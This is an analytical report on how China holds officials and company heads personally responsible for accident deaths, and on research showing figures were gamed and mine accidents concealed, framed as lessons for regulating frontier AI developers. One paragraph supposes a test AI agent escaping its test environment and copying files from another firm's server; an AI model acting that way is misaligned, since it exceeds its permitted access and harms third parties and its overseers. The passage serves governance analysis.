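# Personal Responsibility for AI Safety and the Incentive to Hide Incidents

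## What personal responsibility for safety means and how China assigns it

Personal responsibility for safety means that a government or company names a particular person who must answer when something goes wrong. That person may be a mine manager, a chief executive, a safety officer or the head of a local government. Since the early 2000s, China has done this on a large scale for industrial accidents, tying officials' careers to the number of accident deaths in the places they run. Researchers have measured some of what followed. Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI), where they could name managers at the companies that train the most capable systems and the officials who oversee those companies.

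Around 2010, a provincial government in China could limit how many people were allowed to die in accidents in a city each year. If the city went over the limit, the province would not promote the vice-mayor, however well everything else had gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 100 and the city has reported 99 deaths by mid-December when a scaffold falls and kills two builders. Reporting both deaths would put the city over the limit, even though the vice-mayor did not own the building site or choose the contractor, and may never have heard of either. Early in the year, the limit gives the vice-mayor a good reason to send out more inspectors, but by mid-December it also gives them a reason to hope that one of the deaths will be attributed to something else, such as a heart attack.

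### What a person can answer for

A duty-holder is the person or firm that a rule names as answerable for safety. The vice-mayor bears outcome responsibility, meaning responsibility for whether accidents happen, or how many. Conduct responsibility covers specified acts, such as running a test or keeping a gas alarm working, and a person can breach it even if no accident happens. Reporting responsibility is the duty to tell the authority promptly and truthfully what happened, and it applies even to people who had no part in causing the accident.

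One accident can involve all of these. At about 1 am on 31 May 2026, a group began illegally digging phosphate ore out of a roadside slope in Huize county, in the south-western province of Yunnan. The slope gave way at about 2:30, burying two people and trapping a third. A second collapse during the rescue buried three more, and five people died in all. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reports the investigators' findings, which include failures by people who were nowhere near the slope.

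Outcome responsibility is simple to apply here, because whoever answers for the county's total answers for five more deaths. Conduct responsibility is harder to judge. A deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year before the accident, and none of them found illegal mining. The official fulfilled any duty to inspect, while a duty to find illegal mines would really be a duty to achieve an outcome. A workable conduct duty would have to specify what a good inspection involves, such as where to look and at what hour, before anyone could fairly say that a person had failed it.

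The reporting breach is the clearest. The heads of the county's emergency management and natural resources departments agreed to give the time of the accident as 4:30 am instead of 2:30, although police had taken an emergency call at 2:58, and the county government sent the false time to its superiors. The change did not alter the number of dead. It was plausibly meant to make a late report look prompt, since Chinese rules allow only an hour or two to report such accidents.

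An AI incident fits the scheme less neatly. Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is testing a software agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and copies files from another firm's server. Conduct responsibility works much as it does in a mine. An inspector can check whether the head of security ran the prescribed isolation test before connecting the agent to a network, even if no agent ever escapes. For reporting responsibility, someone has to decide when the reporting period begins, because the engineers may not notice the copied files for a week. Outcome responsibility is harder to apply. Nobody has died, so a regulator would have to choose what to count (escapes, affected firms, money lost), and the developer would have considerable influence over whether an event counted as an escape. Mine deaths are harder to dispute,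 though Chinese officials have found ways to do so.

Personal responsibility is separate from company liability, even when the same accident leads to both. When a company pays a fine or compensation, the money comes from its owners, and a manager who skipped maintenance may have left by then. A personal penalty follows the individual, as a fine on their own income, a blocked promotion or a ban from the job.

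Outcome responsibility is also separate from moral blame, which depends on what someone knew and could have done. The vice-mayor may be blameless and still lose the promotion, while a predecessor who let the inspectorate run down faces no penalty. The system accepts this mismatch because people at the top of a hierarchy can't see how hard a distant official tried, but they believe they can count deaths. Economists have long cautioned that where people can manipulate a measure, weak rewards or none at all may work best. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, start from this caution and use China's accident statistics as their test case, reasoning that deaths ought to be harder to manipulate than most things a government measures.

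### Putting deaths on the scorecard

Cadre evaluation is China's system of scoring officials, or cadres, against targets that affect their pay and promotion. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) was long the dominant target, and improving safety tends to slow growth. Chan and Gao (2012) argue in *Death versus GDP!* that the main purpose of counting fatalities was to move local officials from focusing on GDP towards balancing economic development with social stability.

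The Chinese system treats safety as a target that overrides the others. Officials call this *yipiao foujue*, or "one-vote veto", under which a failure on safety cancels good results on everything else. If safety were instead worth five points in a hundred on the scorecard, an official could lose all five and make up for them with a new factory.

China made officials answerable for disasters before it made them answerable for ordinary accidents. In April 2001 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *国务院关于特大安全事故行政责任追究的规定* (2001), an order on administrative responsibility for exceptionally grave accidents. Under the order, the heads of local governments and their departments could be disciplined or prosecuted if they had neglected their duties over the gravest fires, mine accidents, building failures and similar disasters. It also required local governments to meet at least once a quarter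 to discuss preventing such accidents. But disasters on this scale are so rare that most officials could expect to finish their careers without one.

The death ceilings introduced in 2004 applied everywhere, every year. A death ceiling is the maximum number of accidental deaths allowed in a province or city in a year. Fisman and Wang trace how officials set these ceilings. On 9 January 2004 the State Council issued a decision calling for national and lower-level safety targets and for quarterly death reports from every province. The Work Safety Commission, a State Council body that a vice-premier usually heads, then set the national goal for that year, a 2.5 percent cut. The commission and the State Administration of Work Safety (SAWS), the national regulator at the time, gave each province separate ceilings for coal mining, construction, agriculture, railways and other industries, for road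 deaths and fire deaths, for accidents that killed three or more people or ten or more, and for all deaths together.

SAWS collected the figures each quarter and published them beside the ceilings in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, so readers could see which provinces were close to their limits. Road deaths made up nearly 80 percent of the overall count, so the main number used to judge a province's leaders depended more on traffic than on mines. Fisman and Wang found that one year's deaths also largely determine the next year's ceiling, so a province that does very well can expect a tighter limit.

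From 2005, provinces began dividing their ceilings on deaths among their cities. Some also adopted "No safety, no promotion" rules, which bar local officials from promotion if they exceed their ceiling. Guangdong was first, in 2005, and the others followed only several years later. By June 2015, 20 of China's 31 provincial authorities had such rules. Through them, provincial leaders pass pressure from the central government down to mayors, whose promotions depend on staying within the ceilings. Provinces that adopted the rules reported larger falls in deaths, but Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths clustered just under the ceilings, a sign of altered figures.

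SAWS stopped publishing the numbers at the end of 2011, but officials still had targets to meet. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *2018年全市安全生产工作要点* (2017), the city's work plan for 2018, called for 5 percent fewer deaths than the year before and no more than 20 accidents of the class that kills three to nine people. Jinan Municipal Party Committee and People's Government's *关于深入推进安全生产领域改革发展的实施意见* (2018) set the eastern city's goals for 2020 against a 2015 baseline: 10 percent fewer deaths, 40 percent fewer accidents in the three-to-nine class, and 30 percent fewer deaths per 100 million yuan of GDP, which allows for economic growth. Targets like these reward officials for different things. In Chongqing, an accident with two deaths and few injuries counted toward the target for total deaths but not toward the limit of 20 accidents.

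### Accident tiers and the one-hour rule

Since June 2007, a second set of thresholds has applied alongside the ceilings. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) sort accidents into four tiers by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic loss, and an accident needs to reach only one of a tier's three thresholds to enter it. The tiers are divided at 3, 10 and 30 deaths, at 10, 50 and 100 serious injuries, and at 10, 50 and 100 million yuan in losses. A number exactly on a dividing line belongs to the higher tier. English translations of the tier names vary, and Chinese state media often use "major" for the tier called "serious" here.

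The tier determines how far up the hierarchy the report must go, who investigates, and how large the fines are. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, sets the fines.

| Tier | Deaths | News must reach | Investigating government | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on its head (share of last year's income) |
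|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0–2 | City | County | 300,000–1 million | 40% |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | Province | City | 1–2 million | 60% |
| Serious | 10–29 | State Council | Province | 2–10 million | 80% |
| Extremely serious | 30 or more | State Council | State Council, or a department it authorises | 10–20 million | 100% |

People at the scene of an accident must tell the head of the company at once. The head then has one hour to tell the safety regulator of the county or a higher government. Each regulator has at most two hours to pass the report up to the next level, according to later articles of the Regulations in the State Council's Chinese text, *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007). News of ten deaths should therefore reach the capital, through the county, city and province, within seven hours of the company head hearing it.

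Companies can also bypass parts of the reporting chain. Under a separate set of measures on handling accident reports, the *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法*, the company itself must tell the provincial regulator within the same hour once an accident reaches the three-death tier, and from the ten-death tier it may report directly to the national regulator. These shortcuts are useful because every official in the chain has their own safety record to protect.

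Accidents in the lower three tiers are reported one level of government above the one that investigates them. For example, a city investigates an accident that kills five people, but the accident is also reported to the province. This is a sensible check, and a higher government may also take over any investigation from a lower one. But the county still investigates accidents in its own territory that kill one or two people, and it may let the company investigate itself when nobody is hurt.

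The company and officials must update their reports if the toll changes within 30 days of the accident (seven for road accidents and fires), for example because an injured victim dies. If the change moves the accident into a higher tier, the higher-level government may open its own investigation.

### The duties on company heads

The head of a company has the main responsibility for its safety. The NPC Standing Committee's law calls this person the "principal person in charge" and gives them seven duties. Six concern conduct, such as setting operating procedures, training staff, spending enough on safety and getting hazards fixed. The seventh is to report accidents promptly and truthfully.

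A head who neglects these duties can be fined 20,000 to 50,000 yuan even if there is no accident. If the head then misses the deadline to fix the problem, the fine rises to between 50,000 and 100,000 yuan and the company has to halt production. If the neglect leads to an accident, the fine is a share of the head's income for the previous year, and that share rises with the death toll, as the table shows. If two managers neglect a gas alarm in the same way, one can lose 40 percent of a year's income and the other 100 percent, depending on how many people were underground at the time.

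The 2007 Regulations still list fines of 30 to 80 percent of income, but any law that sets different penalties overrides them, so the higher 2021 scale applies.

A head who loses the post or receives a criminal sentence over such an accident is also barred from running any company for five years. If the accident was serious or extremely serious, the head is barred for life from running a company in that industry.

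The NPC Standing Committee's law forbids company heads to conceal an accident, delay or falsify the report, or destroy evidence. It also forbids regulators and local governments to hide or delay what they learn. A company head who breaks the rule faces demotion or dismissal and a fine of 60 to 100 percent of a year's income. The 2007 Regulations add a fine of 1 to 5 million yuan on the company for concealing an accident or lying about it. Under the law, officials who do the same face "sanctions", with no amount given, and prosecution if they committed a crime.

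That crime dates from 2006. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) quotes the amendment to the Criminal Law, under which a responsible person who fails to report a safety accident, or reports it falsely, faces up to three years in prison, or up to seven in extreme cases. In October 2026 a court in Yuanping, in the northern province of Shanxi, convicted seven people of failing to report accidents at a group of iron mines, a failure that had delayed rescues (China Daily, *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents*, 2026).

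### The duties on local leaders

The 2001 order covered the heads of local governments, but in practice the most powerful person in a Chinese county or city is the secretary of its Communist Party committee. In April 2018 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued rules on how local Party leaders, as well as government leaders, answer for work safety, the *地方党政领导干部安全生产责任制规定* (2018).

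Penalties under these rules range from a circular criticising the official to suspension, demotion and dismissal. Under the veto, leaders whose superiors hold them responsible for an accident also become ineligible for good annual ratings, honours, and promotion in post or rank for a set period. If the neglect was flagrant and the consequences were serious, investigators can pursue officials who have since transferred, been promoted or retired, which partly addresses the problem of predecessors escaping blame.

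The rules also exempt a leader from responsibility for an accident if investigators establish that the leader had fully carried out the listed duties. On paper, this makes leaders responsible for their conduct rather than for outcomes. But a death ceiling counts deaths regardless of fault, so the same accident can still push a blameless leader's city over its limit.

Provinces wrote their own detailed versions. Under Fujian's, the *福建省党政领导干部安全生产责任制实施细则* (2018), superiors must punish a leader more harshly if late, incomplete or false reports made the accident worse by at least one additional death, three serious injuries or a million yuan in losses. They may be more lenient with a leader who started the rescue at once, stayed at the scene, cooperated with investigators or calmed public opinion. Prompt and honest reporting is not among the five grounds for leniency.

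Party leaders do come under investigation. On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi, killed 82 people. By early June, the county's Party chief, Zhao Yongjin, who had inspected the mine only a few months earlier, was under investigation (Zhang, 2026, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*). Three officials from the county's emergency management system then came under investigation too (Global Times, 2026, *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation*).

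The framework has been fairly stable since 2021. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, does not include the Work Safety Law among the bills for review, and it lists a revision of the separate Mine Safety Law only as a project still in preparation. Recent changes mostly concern conduct and procedure. A law on handling hazardous chemicals, from production through storage to transport, took effect on 1 May 2026, as announced in Xinhua's *China adopts hazardous chemicals safety law* (2025). The Ministry of Emergency Management, which now does the work of SAWS, has issued new rules on how its officers impose penalties, in force since February 2026. In January 2026 it also sought comments on a draft regulation on finding and fixing hazards before they cause accidents, in its *应急管理部关于公开征求《生产安全事故隐患排查治理条例（草案征求意见稿）》意见的通知* (2026).

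After five accidents killed 179 people within three months in late 2016, China's State Administration of Work Safety proposed prosecuting business owners for hazardous conditions. Yu An, a law professor at Tsinghua University, complained in ENR's *China Enacts Law Making Owners Liable for Jobsite Accidents* that the authorities had previously looked only at "the actual damage".

### Nine deaths and ten

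On 18 January 2026 a spherical tank at a steel plant in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, ruptured and exploded after years of corrosion and stress damage. The blast killed ten people and injured 84, according to *62 held accountable over fatal blast at north China steel plant* (董, 2026). With nine deaths, the accident would have fallen in a lower tier, assuming that fewer than 50 of the injuries were serious and the direct loss was under 50 million yuan.

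Whether nine or ten people die, the company head must tell the local and regional regulators within the first hour. If nine die, the report does not have to go above the region (Inner Mongolia ranks as a province), but if ten die, it must also go to the national regulator, which must inform the State Council immediately.

The death toll also determines who investigates. If nine people had died, the investigation would have gone to the city government of Baotou, whose own departments help oversee the plant. Because ten died, it went to the region, whose emergency management department published the report on 2 August. This is probably the most important difference for local officials, since at ten deaths they lose control over who writes the account of what they did.

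At the tenth death, the company's fine rises from 1–2 million yuan to 2–10 million. The regulator must also ask for the company's closure if the accident happened because its safety conditions fell short of the legal standard. A head who had neglected the legal duties and earned 500,000 yuan the year before would pay a fine of 400,000 yuan instead of 300,000. The bigger change for the head is the lifetime ban from the industry, which is possible only when at least ten people die.

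A tenth death in an accident adds one to the count of total deaths, as the ninth did, but it matters much more for the targets on grave accidents. Chongqing's 2018 plan allowed up to 20 accidents in the tier that includes accidents with nine deaths. It set no allowance for accidents with ten or more deaths and told officials to prevent them.

Investigators held 62 people accountable in Baotou, but not all of them received heavy penalties. Police arrested seven plant employees, the investigators recommended in their report that six more people be sent to the judicial authorities, and four companies received administrative penalties. City and district officials and government bodies had to submit written self-examinations to their superiors.

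Eighty-four people were injured, so the tenth death could also have come later. The region could have taken the case away from the city if a plant worker had died in hospital on the twenty-fifth day, but not on the fortieth.

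## Whether death targets saved lives or changed the figures

Reported accident deaths in China fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8 percent a year. Safer mines and roads would lower the reported total, but so would gaming, which means improving one's evaluation without improving what it is meant to measure. The total alone is not enough to tell how much of the fall was real, so researchers have looked for places where honest effort and gaming should affect the figures differently. The ceiling is a good place to look because a single death matters much more to an official there than anywhere else.

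### Provinces just under the ceiling

Fisman and Wang copied the published figures by hand from the *People's Daily* and obtained some missing quarters from SAWS. This gave them year-end figures from 2005 to 2012 for total deaths and for seven narrower categories, such as coal mining, roads, fires, and accidents that killed three or more people. For each province, category and year, they divided reported deaths by the ceiling. A ratio of 0.95 means a province used 95 percent of its allowance, and a ratio above 1 means it missed the target.

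The 248 ratios for all deaths together, one for each of 31 provinces in each of eight years, averaged 0.94. Many were just under 1 and very few were just over it. If nobody had altered the figures, chance should have put about as many at 1.01 as at 0.99.

To check whether this could be chance, they used economist Justin McCrary's test for manipulation around a threshold. They sorted the ratios into narrow bins, then fitted one smooth line to the bin counts below 1 and another to the counts above it. If only luck decides which side a province lands on, the two lines should reach the threshold at about the same height. The line for ratios above 1 was far lower there. The gap was more than four times its standard error (z = −4.23), which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

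They then repeated the analysis with the deaths reported by the end of September, when a province on track to use exactly its full allowance would have used about 75 percent of it. They found no clear break at 0.75 in any category except coal. Many provinces had almost used up their coal allowance by September, and the September coal figures had an even sharper break at 1. In the other categories the break appeared only in the last quarter, so whatever caused it happened between October and December.

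Honest effort could explain part of this. A province close to its limit in October can close mines, stop building work until January and put more police on the roads, which would save lives for at least a few weeks. But it would be hard to land just under the ceiling so reliably this way. The average province reported about 2,960 deaths a year, or roughly 740 a quarter, and chance alone typically moves a count of 740 by about 27. Even if officials knew the exact count through September and could bring the expected total to 1 percent under the ceiling, chance would push them over it about one year in seven, a risk they could avoid by editing the final figure.

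The break was statistically significant in every category, but smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people. Such deaths are harder to hide or relabel, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. But officials also have less control over rare disasters, so real efforts to keep deaths within the targets might produce the same pattern.

### How a death drops out of the count

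Officials may have stayed under the death ceiling by manipulating the figures without hiding any deaths. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Fisman said that he and Wang were "not claiming that deaths went unreported". They claimed that officials found some way to fudge the numbers. One way is misclassification, or recording an event under a heading that does not count against the duty-holder.

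The seven-day rule for road deaths made it easy to change the figures. Fisman and Wang take the example from a 2007 report in the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly*. A death counted toward the road ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the crash, and officials classed later deaths as natural. Local governments therefore had a reason to keep crash victims alive for at least a week, especially near the end of the year. This was expensive, but nobody had to lie, and some patients may have benefited from the extra care.

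Officials also had some discretion over which deaths counted as workplace deaths. In October 2007 SAWS issued a note on identifying workplace accidents, which clarified that deaths at unlicensed firms counted. Presumably some officials had been leaving them out. The note had no legal authority, so the practice may well have continued.

The official totals were also suspiciously low from the start. China reported 98,738 road deaths in 2005, or about 7.6 for every 100,000 people, which was about half the American rate. Its reported workplace death rate was almost identical to the American one, although China was much poorer. Fisman and Wang take these comparisons as signs of large-scale under-reporting. Under-reporting makes the later decline misleading only if officials missed a growing share of deaths, because missing the same share every year would leave the trend unchanged. Fisman and Wang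 cite a 2011 article in the medical journal *The Lancet*, which argued that the missed share of road deaths had grown since 2004.

Even if officials could lower the figures, they had reasons to stop just below the ceiling. Suspiciously low numbers might have attracted an audit, and a very good year would have brought the province a tighter ceiling. Fisman and Wang also checked whether provinces padded their figures upward to protect the next year's allowance. They could test this only for the category covering industry, commerce and non-coal mining, which has figures from before 2004. They found no sign of padding, because large yearly falls in deaths were about as common after 2004 as before.

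The researchers had no independent count of deaths and no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending, so they are cautious about what the clustering proves. Provinces may have become safer and then adjusted the final figure to be sure of passing, or they may have changed only the figures and stayed near the ceiling to avoid attention. The researchers add that the central government may not have minded much. If it aimed to prevent public discontent, a published decline might have served that aim whether or not workplaces were safer.

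### What rival officials can see

Fisman and Wang had only totals, and in every category but one the data started after the ceilings did. Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, used records of individual accidents from before and after ceilings were introduced. The data, described in the article's *Online Appendix* (2023), cover 13,350 fatal accidents reported between July 2000 and December 2005, with the time, place, cause and number of deaths for each. Some provinces had included a death cap in their management of safety targets by 2004, while the comparison provinces did not do so before 2006. Liu measured how recorded deaths changed in each group and subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national safety campaign.

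Provinces with a cap recorded 33.8 percent fewer deaths and 29.4 percent fewer accidents than expected from the comparison provinces. These are relative falls. In the simplest version of the comparison, recorded deaths rose in both groups after 2004, but they rose less in the provinces with a cap.

Liu found that the fall came entirely from sectors where officials elsewhere could not observe accidents. The explanation is that superiors judge officials against each other. If one province leaves out 50 deaths, its rivals drop in the ranking, so they have a good reason to expose it. They can do so only if they know about the deaths. Road accidents are relatively easy for outsiders to notice because, for example, a truck from one province may overturn in another. An official in the next province is much less likely to hear of two deaths in a remote mine.

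Rivalry between officials can keep reports truthful without an honest inspector. Officials who are willing to cheat may report truthfully only because competitors would notice a lie. If superiors judged each official against a separate fixed target, rivals would gain nothing by exposing each other.

The table shows Liu's estimates for deaths, converted into percentages. The brackets contain approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the appendix.

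| Effect of a cap on recorded deaths | All sectors | Roads | All other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly figures by province | −34% (−51 to −10) | +61% (−47 to +388) | −42% (−57 to −24) |
| Yearly figures by city | −19% (−35 to +2) | +15% (−10 to +47) | −32% (−43 to −20) |

The provincial figures are very weak evidence about roads, because the range is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one in other sectors. The city figures are much better evidence, because they make a fall of more than about 10 percent in recorded road deaths unlikely. Liu also tried monthly figures by province and got mixed results, which Liu attributes to missing data. To check the method, Liu assigned imaginary caps to four randomly chosen comparison provinces 5,000 times, and the estimated effects centred on zero, as they should.

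The accident records are also far from complete. They cover 13,350 accidents over five and a half years, with an average of 3.25 deaths each. That is about 43,000 deaths, less than half the official count of road deaths for 2005 alone. Liu treats the records as if they were a random sample, but the road accidents in them were larger on average than the other accidents (about six deaths against fewer than five), and large accidents are harder to hide regardless of who is monitoring.

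Even if the pattern is real, misreporting may not explain all of it. Coal mines account for 7,661 of the 13,350 accidents, and officials have far more power over mines than over roads, because they can shut a dangerous pit within a day but can't shut the highways. Honest officials under pressure would therefore also achieve a larger fall in mining than in traffic. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, since Liu infers misreporting from the difference between sectors.

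Liu also found that recorded accidents with three deaths fell by about 44 percent, while those with two did not rise. Three deaths put an accident in a more serious class, so officials might have been expected to report some of these accidents as having two. If they had done this often, recorded accidents with two deaths should have become more common. Instead, it seems that whole accidents were left out of the records or did not happen.

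Fisman and Wang also found a break at the ceiling for road deaths. Their finding and Liu's can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because a rival official may learn of a highway crash but is unlikely to know whether a victim died in hospital on the seventh day or the eighth.

### The case that fewer people died

The strongest evidence for a real improvement comes from coal mining. Wright (2021) reviews the official data in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* and concludes that it is "almost impossible" that there has been no remarkable improvement since 2003. Wright accepts that the figures are not always reliable, but argues that any believable amount of concealment would be too small to explain the reported improvement.

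According to China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* (2021), at least 7,000 coal miners died in China in 2002, while the official count for 2020 was 228. Even if officials hid one death in three in 2002 and two in three in 2020, the true numbers would be 10,500 and 684, a fall of more than 93 percent. If 7,000 miners had also died in 2020, officials would have had to hide about 97 of every 100 deaths. Hiding deaths was also getting harder over this period, because more witnesses had smartphones and social media accounts.

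China was still mining nearly 4 billion tons of coal a year in 2020, when the official rate was 0.058 deaths per million tons, so an end to mining does not explain the fall in deaths.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from holding officials accountable. Wright thinks China's economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's financial health were important, but that state commitment and policy were central to at least the speed and size of the improvement. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights organisation, mainly credits the closure and merging of mines, especially in Shanxi at the end of the 2000s, and then falling demand and prices for domestic coal, which led to about a million miners losing their jobs. It sees little evidence that mine operators care much more about safety than they used to. It also says that most local safety offices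 are understaffed, and that their officials spend most of their time writing up accidents and have little time or incentive for routine inspections.

These explanations overlap, because closing small, dangerous mines is one of the most effective ways for an official to meet a death target. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* describes how Sichuan officials were embarrassed that their province had the most small mines in the country while Shanxi was closing so many of its own. Sichuan's head of workplace safety spoke of an "unfolding competition on workplace safety", and the province set specific safety targets for all its cities.

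Shi and Xi looked for this competition in quarterly figures for 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. They found that coal deaths in a city tended to fall when they fell in the other coal cities of its province. Very roughly, a 10 percent fall in the other cities went with a fall of nearly 4 percent in that city. They found no such link between cities within 250 kilometres of each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, and only a slight one at 300 kilometres. Neighbouring cities share geology and coal prices whichever province they are in, but only cities in the same province have leaders who compete for the same promotions. The link was also stronger between cities of similar wealth, whose leaders are the most likely rivals, and grew stronger after 2005, when the central government tightened its penalties for accidents.

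But a mayor could respond to a rival city's lower death count by hiding deaths instead of closing a mine. To test for this, Shi and Xi left out the fourth quarter, when Fisman and Wang had found signs of manipulation, and the link hardly changed. They also checked whether the link was stronger in cities far from the provincial capital, where supervision is weaker, and it was not. These tests make it less likely that false figures produced the whole pattern, but they don't rule it out. Shi and Xi themselves stress that superiors compare cities every quarter, so officials had reasons to cheat all year. They also acknowledge in a footnote that if leaders both suppress reports and work on safety, the two are difficult to separate.

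Chan and Gao defend the targets as a sensible answer to a system in which responsibility for safety had been unclear, and as a way for the central government to supervise local officials. This benefit doesn't depend on every figure being exact. An official who has to account for deaths every quarter at least has a reason to find out which mines are dangerous, while one judged only on growth might prefer not to know.

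### The promotion rules and well-connected companies

The "No safety, no promotion" rules offer a more direct test, because provinces adopted them at different times. Among the 15 provinces that adopted them during the study period, Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths exceeded the ceiling in 19 percent of cases before the rules and 12 percent afterwards. After they accounted for economic growth and differences between provinces, categories and years, the rules were associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of exceeding a ceiling. This effect is large but uncertain. The p-value was 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about one time in eleven. When they included provinces whose rules did not change during the period, the effect was half the size and the p-value rose to 0.21.

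It is also unclear whether the rules saved any lives. Among provinces that met their ceilings, the ratios were almost the same with the rules as without them. But fewer provinces with the rules exceeded their ceilings, as one would expect if officials manipulated the final figure more. Fisman and Wang suggest that the rules may even have made it easier to collude on the numbers, because provincial and local officials now both wanted them low.

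Fisman and Wang's study of individual companies, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), is more persuasive. They followed publicly listed companies in dangerous industries, such as mining, chemicals, metal smelting and construction, from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government. Connected companies had two to three times as many worker deaths per employee. The gap remained when they compared the same company in years with and without such an executive, so it was not only because former officials joined more dangerous companies.

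The likely reason is that these companies' connections kept inspectors away until a fatal accident happened. In years without one, Fisman and Wang found no media reports of major safety violations at any connected company, while about 5 percent of comparable companies without connections had one, though the numbers are small and the difference could be chance. In years with a death, the rate was about 16 percent for both groups.

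They use a simple model to explain why tougher promotion rules might matter most at these companies. Suppose a company that skimps on safety has a probability *p* of a fatal accident in each of two periods. If an accident in the first period forces the company to fix its safety problems, the chance of an accident over both periods is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*. An official who is sure that the company is skimping will inspect it only if this chance, multiplied by the career loss from a death, is greater than the loss from inspecting. As an invented example, let *p* be 0.1, so that the chance of an accident is 19 percent. If the official loses 20 points for a death and 10 for annoying a former mayor, the expected loss from doing nothing is 3.8 points, and the official does not inspect. If a new rule raises the loss for a death to 100 points, the expected loss from doing nothing becomes 19, and the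 official inspects.

The data fit this fairly well. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and by 30 percent at other companies. Deaths were falling everywhere in these years, so the 30 percent may reflect the general trend. The extra fall at connected companies remained after Fisman and Wang controlled for differences between companies and for whatever else was changing in each province in each year.

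These figures are harder to manipulate than a province's total, but manipulation is still possible. Listed companies have to disclose fatal accidents to investors, and Fisman and Wang compared these disclosures with government records and, when neither source had any information, with newspaper reports. They never found an accident with three or more deaths that the media had reported and official sources had not. When they counted only accidents with at least three deaths, connected companies still had about three times as many as unconnected ones. This check supports the gap between connected and unconnected companies more directly than it supports the fall after the rules. Connected companies may also find it easier to hide deaths, and the rules gave local officials a new reason to help them.

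In provinces with the rules, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than other companies to be fined for pollution. Fisman and Wang found no such difference in provinces without the rules. They suspect that executives who could no longer use their influence to get around safety inspections used it to avoid pollution controls instead.

### Reading the figures when both are true

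The recent national figures are harder to interpret because, from 2015, the authorities left "non-production accidents" out of the total for work deaths. China Labour Bulletin notes that the exact method remains opaque. The change caused a significant drop in the reported total between 2015 and 2016, so the fall of about 77 percent between 2005 and 2019 overstates the improvement. Coal deaths fell by 96 percent over the same years. The change probably affects them less, since a gas explosion in a working mine is clearly a production accident.

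The findings for the period before 2015 differ in how much gaming they would require. A province heading for a ratio of 1.02 can report 0.99 by leaving out only about 3 percent of its deaths. Many provinces doing this would produce the break that Fisman and Wang found, but it would explain very little of a 45 percent fall. False figures could account for the whole fall only if officials hid more deaths each year. If 1,000 people really died every year in a province that reported an 8 percent annual fall, it would have to hide 80 deaths in the first year and about 440 in the seventh. Officials who had cheated once would be under pressure to cheat more, because each year's ceiling was based on the previous year's reported deaths. But a province that leaves out nearly half of its deaths is much easier to catch than one that leaves out a few in December.

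The fall in reported deaths probably reflects a substantial real improvement and a smaller, uneven amount of gaming. The evidence of improvement is strongest for coal, where the fall is far too large to have been faked. It is weaker for roads, which accounted for most of the deaths and where the official figures looked too low from the beginning. Timing may also matter, because Liu studied only the first two years of the caps, before the wave of mine closures at the end of the decade, and officials who need quick results can alter reports much faster than they can make mines safer.

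The improvement itself is much more certain than the death targets' share of it. China was also becoming richer, closing mines and strengthening its safety regulator, and no study compares provinces that had targets with provinces that made these changes without them. The company study comes closest to isolating the effect of personal incentives, but it covers only listed companies.

Gaming made the figures less useful for judging officials, more than it did for tracking the national trend. A 3 percent adjustment is small beside a 45 percent decline, but it can decide which of two mayors gets promoted. Fisman and Wang point out that the figures are still somewhat informative, because an official who can adjust them will miss the target only when things have gone very badly. A province at 1.2 times its target almost certainly has a problem, but one at 0.99 may have had either a safe year or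 a bad one that a hospital helped to hide.

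## When covering up an accident pays

Altered totals don't show who hid which accident, or how. Yang and colleagues instead collected individual cover-ups at Chinese coal mines. They searched investigation reports from the national coal mine safety regulator and its provincial bureaus, court judgments in an online database run by the Supreme People's Court, and WiseNews, an archive of stories from the main Chinese news agencies. They checked each case by hand and found 180 cover-ups of accidents that killed 1,053 people in total. They had at least two kinds of source for 70 of the cover-ups.

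### Cover-ups that failed

All 180 of these accidents were discovered, and nobody knows how many others stayed hidden. The list doesn't even include every failed cover-up, since the regulator reported 89 for 2006 alone. The cases are good evidence of how people hide accidents, but not of how often they do.

In 153 cases the people involved tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27 they reported too few deaths, almost always leaving out just enough to bring the accident down one tier. The choice seems to depend on size, probably because more deaths mean more families to keep quiet. The accidents that people tried to hide completely killed 4.5 miners on average, and the ones with a false toll killed 13.3. After a gas explosion killed 36 miners at the Jiajiabao mine in Shanxi in July 2005, the owner had 17 of the bodies taken to Inner Mongolia and reported 19 deaths. The director of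 the coal industry bureau, the mine's chief engineer and a deputy head of the rescue team planned this, and the county's deputy Party secretary and deputy head approved it.

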